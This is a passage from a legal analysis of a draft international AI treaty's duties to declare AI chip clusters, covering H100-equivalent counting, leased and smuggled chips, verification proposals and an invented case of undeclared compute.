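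Secret private runs are harder to classify. Read literally, the clause puts a state in breach as soon as a company starts an unreported run, because the drafters expressly included private runs and did not limit the duty to "known" ones. But a state cannot report a run in advance if it does not know about it. A government would also point to Article IV(2)(g), which deals with runs that a party "discovers", and argue that unknown runs fall only under that provision. The claimant would reply that (g) has a separate purpose, because it also requires the state to halt the run, and that a duty to act after discovering a run does not excuse the failure to report it. The claimant's reading fits the words better. A judge who found it too harsh could still hold that the state owes only diligence in finding private runs.

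"Discovers" is a poor choice because a government that never looks will discover nothing, whereas the International Court of Justice's test also covers what a state should have learned. The draft could fix this with "discovers or should have discovered".

The report must include "all" training code and data but only "an estimate" of the total FLOP. A sincere estimate that turns out to be 20 per cent too low therefore does not breach the duty, but leaving out a dataset does.

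Article V(1) raises the familiar question of whether "ensure" creates an obligation of result or of conduct. The best argument for an obligation of result is that the next paragraph requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which shows that the drafters knew how to write a duty of effort and did not write one in V(1). The best argument for an obligation of conduct comes from the draft's own appendix. Under its timetable, authorities register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Article V(3) gives them 120 days for clusters of every size. If these were obligations of result, a party that followed the timetable exactly would be in breach for months.

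A court could not rely heavily on that appendix. Judges may consult a treaty's preparatory work to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity, but these notes are by researchers and would count as preparatory work only if the negotiating states used them in the negotiations.

Paragraph V(2) also limits how strictly a judge can read V(1). Suppose a private buyer quietly assembles 24 H100s from second-hand sales, and the state misses it despite reasonable monitoring. The state has complied with V(2), but if it were still in breach of V(1), the leniency of V(2) would have little effect. It seems best to read V(1) as a guarantee for clusters that existed when the treaty began and to let V(2) govern clusters formed later.

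Article V(5) is the draft's closest equivalent to the declarations of chemicals and nuclear material. The register must give the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in covered clusters, and serial numbers "where available". That qualifier protects a state that lacks a serial number but not one that gets the quantity wrong. From the second register onwards, the word "accurate" makes the correctness of the contents an obligation of result. The draft allows no margin of error, and Article V has no procedure for corrections. Under Article XI, a party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify, but explaining an error does not excuse it.

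The reference to "their" clusters leaves a more serious gap. V(1) covers clusters within a party's jurisdiction, which suggests that Malaysia must account for chips that an American company owns in a Malaysian data centre. V(5) does not repeat the jurisdiction wording, so each government could honestly think that the chips belonged on the other's register.

### Counting clusters and H100-equivalents

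An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with computing capacity or memory above 16 H100-equivalents. One of its examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. If three companies own one server each, each company has only eight chips and may think it has nothing to report. This mistake is similar to a ministry applying the chemical export threshold to each company separately, and it has the same solution. The ministry has to collect returns from companies below the threshold and add them up itself.

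People can also exceed the memory limit without realizing it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's later H200 is no faster on the draft's measure but has 141 gigabytes, so ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes and form a covered cluster, even though their computing capacity is only 10 H100-equivalents.

To convert other chips, the draft multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

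989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,824 for one H100

A single H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, which is its speed of 989 trillion operations per second multiplied by the operations' bit length of 16. By coincidence, 16 H100s together run at 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations per second. A clerk who mistakes one measure for the other therefore makes a sixteenfold error that is easy to miss, because the two figures are the same.

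The formula can give the same chip two different scores, and the draft does not specify which to use. A hypothetical chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 12,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers scores 32,000 at 16 bits and 48,000 at 4 bits, which makes it equivalent to either about two H100s or about three.

Declared figures can differ much more when companies ignore the formula. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which describes a system for metering data centres, compared ratings calculated from manufacturers' specifications with published values calibrated by measurement. The calculated rating was 31.1 per cent below the measured one for the Chinese Ascend 910B and 74.2 per cent above it for AMD's MI300X (1.55 H100s against 0.89). The draft's formula rates the MI300X at about 1.32 H100s. Companies that each correctly counted 10,000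 MI300X chips could therefore declare 8,900 H100-equivalents using the measured rating, 13,200 using the formula, or 15,500 using the rating calculated from specifications.

The draft bases its total for "effective" computing capacity on the rated speed of each chip, although the word might suggest measured performance. A state that applies this method correctly has declared the right number, much as a state that uses the agreed factor has reported its emissions correctly. If a treaty names no method, inspectors and the ministry could reasonably reach totals that differ by several per cent. A register of chip models and quantities avoids most of this disagreement because anyone can redo the conversion.

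### How company records lose track of chips

Leases complicate declarations of compute because two companies have a claim to the same chips. The owner lists them as its property, while the lessee records them as capacity it uses. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare both what they own and what they use, which lets a verifier compare the two. If a treaty requires only a national total, the ministry has to choose one source or remove the duplicates. A vague form could also lead both companies to leave the chips out, though this is an inference from how leases work.

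There is evidence of resale and smuggling. In March 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of diverting servers to China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false records named it as the end user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China, and at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025.

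The indictment also alleges that the conspirators deceived people who came to check by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real ones had allegedly left. Before a US government inspection that December, a broker and others were allegedly filmed using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty under an agreement dated 12 November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

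If the allegations are true, one fraud would have made two declarations inaccurate. The country where the buyer was based would have counted servers it no longer had, and China would have left them out if it relied on official import records. Switching on a few of the machines would have exposed the fraud to an inspector, but only checking their stickers against a register of serial numbers would not have.

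Nobody knows how common chip smuggling is. According to the draft, smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A range that wide may justify an inspection, but no claimant could use it to prove that a declared figure is wrong.

Chips in transit can drop out of both countries' records, much as chemicals shipped in December and received in January cause mismatches. Article V(6) of the draft requires notice of the transfer, and Article VI has the technical body monitor new chips until installation, but neither assigns the chips to a country in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. A registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction would go further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares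 such a registry to nuclear material accountancy and rates it feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Honest companies would be less likely to double-count or omit chips if the registry always named one holder for each.

A declaration can be inaccurate even if every company account behind it is correct. Companies usually remove broken chips from their asset lists, but Article V(7) of the draft treats a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. A ministry that compiles its register from company accounts will therefore report too few chips.

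Different closing dates also cause gaps. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a study of cloud-computing bills, offers a rough guide to handling them. It used simulated bills with up to 8 per cent unrecorded use, and moved half of the last six hours' use into the next billing period. After the method removed the effects of timing, prices and idle capacity, the remaining gap matched the planted unrecorded spending to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill. The test used invented data and covered computing time rather than chips, but it makes sense to follow the same order with declarations and remove differences of date before treating a gap as evidence of anything. The method missed a little of the unrecorded use because that use fell close to the end of the period. A company could similarly pass off hidden chips as late deliveries, so the inspectors should ask for delivery papers.

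### How accurate the verification proposals want declarations to be

Verification researchers mostly discuss what an inspector could detect rather than what a state has promised. Baker and colleagues concentrate on clusters with thousands of chips, partly because monitoring smaller ones would intrude more and require more precise methods. They suggest that a verifier might accept 90 per cent confidence. They also propose setting the thresholds for individual checks at half the level of the overall rule, because two small omissions could add up to a large one. A state that has promised to declare "all" its chips still breaches that promise if it leaves out 500, even though the omission may be too small for anyone to look for.

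Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to an ambiguous finding by first asking for clarification. It could then investigate the facility more closely, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from committing many doubtful violations that together amount to a serious one. This sequence suits a gap in a declaration because most of the possible explanations are innocent and easy to check.

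The proposal for assigning blame between a cloud provider and its customer is less convincing. It would treat silence from a party with a duty to report as a possible sign of complicity. That may be fair when the duty is clear. But when a form does not specify whether the provider or the customer must report, two silent companies may both be honest, and their silence is better evidence of a flaw in the form than of complicity.

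The draft's appendix distinguishes clusters that authorities "accidentally overlooked" from those that states deliberately concealed, and treats concealment as the more critical worry. Article V does not make this distinction in the duty to file an accurate register, but paragraph 3 separately prohibits parties from concealing chips to evade consolidation. Intent therefore matters to that prohibition, but even an innocent omission makes the register inaccurate.

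Better technology would not necessarily find omissions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for instance, proposes a device to monitor the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This could show whether the operator of a known cluster described its use truthfully, but nobody would install the device in a hall missing from the register.

### An invented case: 48,000 missing H100-equivalents

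The following case is invented. A treaty requires each party to declare by 30 April the AI chips in covered clusters on its territory, as they stood on 31 March. A state adds up its company returns and declares 1,200,000 H100-equivalents. In June, inspectors who use the same conversion find 1,248,000. The gap is 48,000, or 4 per cent of the declared figure, and it has three causes:

- **Late installation:** 12,000 entered the country and went into service in April, after the data cut-off.
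- **A leased hall:** 30,000 sat in a hall whose owner and tenant each left the reporting to the other.
- **Fraud:** 6,000 belonged to a company that kept them running but produced false invoices to show that it had sold them abroad.

The ministry has a reporting law and audits a tenth of companies each year. Its form does not specify who reports leased chips. The invoices looked genuine, and nobody had warned the ministry about them.

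Excluding the late installations, the true figure on 31 March was 1,236,000 and the gap was 36,000, or 3 per cent. The table gives an assessment of each part under four possible wordings. Under the wording in the last row, the state "shall ensure that its declaration includes all" the chips.

| Wording | 12,000 installed after the cut-off | 30,000 in the leased hall | 6,000 hidden with false invoices |
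|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall declare all" | No breach | Breach | Breach, unless force majeure applies |
| "Shall report from required records, subject to correction" | No breach | Probably a breach of the duty to keep records | Probably no breach, if the state corrects promptly |
| "Shall make every reasonable effort to provide" | No breach | Probably a breach | No breach |
| "Shall ensure" | No breach | Breach on the strict reading, and probably on the diligence reading | Breach on the strict reading, which is slightly better; none on the diligence reading |

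The late chips are an easy case only because this treaty names a cut-off date, which the draft's Article V(5) does not. If the ministry had chosen 31 March itself, a claimant could argue that an "accurate" register filed on 30 April must include chips installed on 12 April. The state would answer that every count must close some time before filing. A court would probably accept a gap of a few weeks if the ministry stated the date openly, but not if it chose the date to leave out a delivery it knew was coming. The answer also changes if the 12,000 chips were already in the country on 31 March but still in their crates, because the draft's definition covers "any set of AI chips" above the limit and does not require them to be installed.

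**The leased hall and its records.** If the ministry only added up the companies' returns, it faithfully reported what it had. But under the nuclear model, the state must also arrange for records of everything in each area, and nobody kept the necessary record for the leased hall. The ministry would avoid a breach only if the treaty defined the required records as whatever companies choose to file, which would make the duty nearly worthless.

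**The leased hall and reasonable effort.** The weakest point in the ministry's case is its form. Because the form does not assign leased chips to anyone, it will produce the same omission wherever companies lease, which makes this one hard to attribute to bad luck. The hall was also hard to overlook. It would have drawn roughly 30 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing the returns with large electricity connections should have exposed it.

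If the treaty requires records that meet set standards, and the false invoices deceived competent bookkeepers, the state reported faithfully. If it requires records that show *all* chips, as South Korea's safeguards agreement did for changes in its nuclear material, the false entry is also a failure. A duty to count the chips physically would also count against the state, because someone walking through the building would see the machines that the invoices hid. The phrase "subject to correction" protects the state only until it learns that its figure is wrong. If it has the inspectors' findings in June and has not corrected its figure by September, it has committed a new breach.

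The strict reading of "ensure" is slightly better because the clause concerns the state's own document, not the companies' behaviour. Force majeure is unlikely to help the state with the false invoices, under either that reading or "shall declare all", because fraud by traders is a known risk in this market.

More facts about supervision would change several of these outcomes:

| Added fact | Effect |
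|---|---|
| The form made owners responsible for leased halls, and the ministry checked returns against electricity connections but received false readings for this hall | Probably no breach for the hall under "every reasonable effort" or the diligence reading of "ensure" |
| The tenant had asked the ministry who should report, and nobody replied | Clear breach for the hall under both |
| The supposed buyer's government had written that the 6,000 chips never arrived, and the ministry did nothing | Breach for the hidden chips under both |
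| The ministry had never audited any company | Probable breach for the hidden chips under both, even if an audit would have missed them |
| An official had helped to prepare the invoices | Breach for the hidden chips under all four wordings |

None of the first four facts affects "shall declare all". They could matter there only to what follows from the breach.

The quality of an audit matters, not just whether one took place. Suppose the ministry had visited the company and relied on stickers to count the remaining servers. That might have been enough in 2024. But prosecutors published photographs of staged replicas in March 2026, and a ministry that still relies on stickers after that will have more trouble showing diligence, because the standard rises with what states know. An audit would also be weak evidence of diligence if the auditor had accepted lodging from the company. According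 to EconoTimes, the indictment in the server case alleges that one of the manufacturer's auditors was away and staying with a buyer.

If the owner and tenant had both reported the leased hall, the state would have declared 1,260,000 chips, which is 24,000 too many. The declaration would have satisfied "shall declare all" for the hall, but not a duty to file an "accurate" register. The surplus would also have concealed the 6,000 hidden chips from inspectors who compared only the totals, because they would have seen no shortfall. A treaty avoids this problem if it requires inspectors to compare serial numbers or the figures for individual halls.

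Percentages are a poor guide to how much an omission matters. The hidden chips are 0.5 per cent of the declared figure, so a margin of 1 per cent on the national total would excuse them. Yet by the draft's estimates, 6,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training runs, in about two days. The 30,000 in the leased hall could do it in under ten hours. A margin makes sense for differences in conversion, but it should not cover clusters missing from the declaration.

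Under the draft itself, the state would be in breach of Article V(5) for both the hall and the hidden chips, because its register was inaccurate. The Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes. These require credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence, which a forgotten hall running an old chatbot would not provide. But Article II presumes this aim for any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits. If the tenant had used the hall for a single banned run, the presumption would apply, and the draft does not give the state a defence based on its ministry's diligence.
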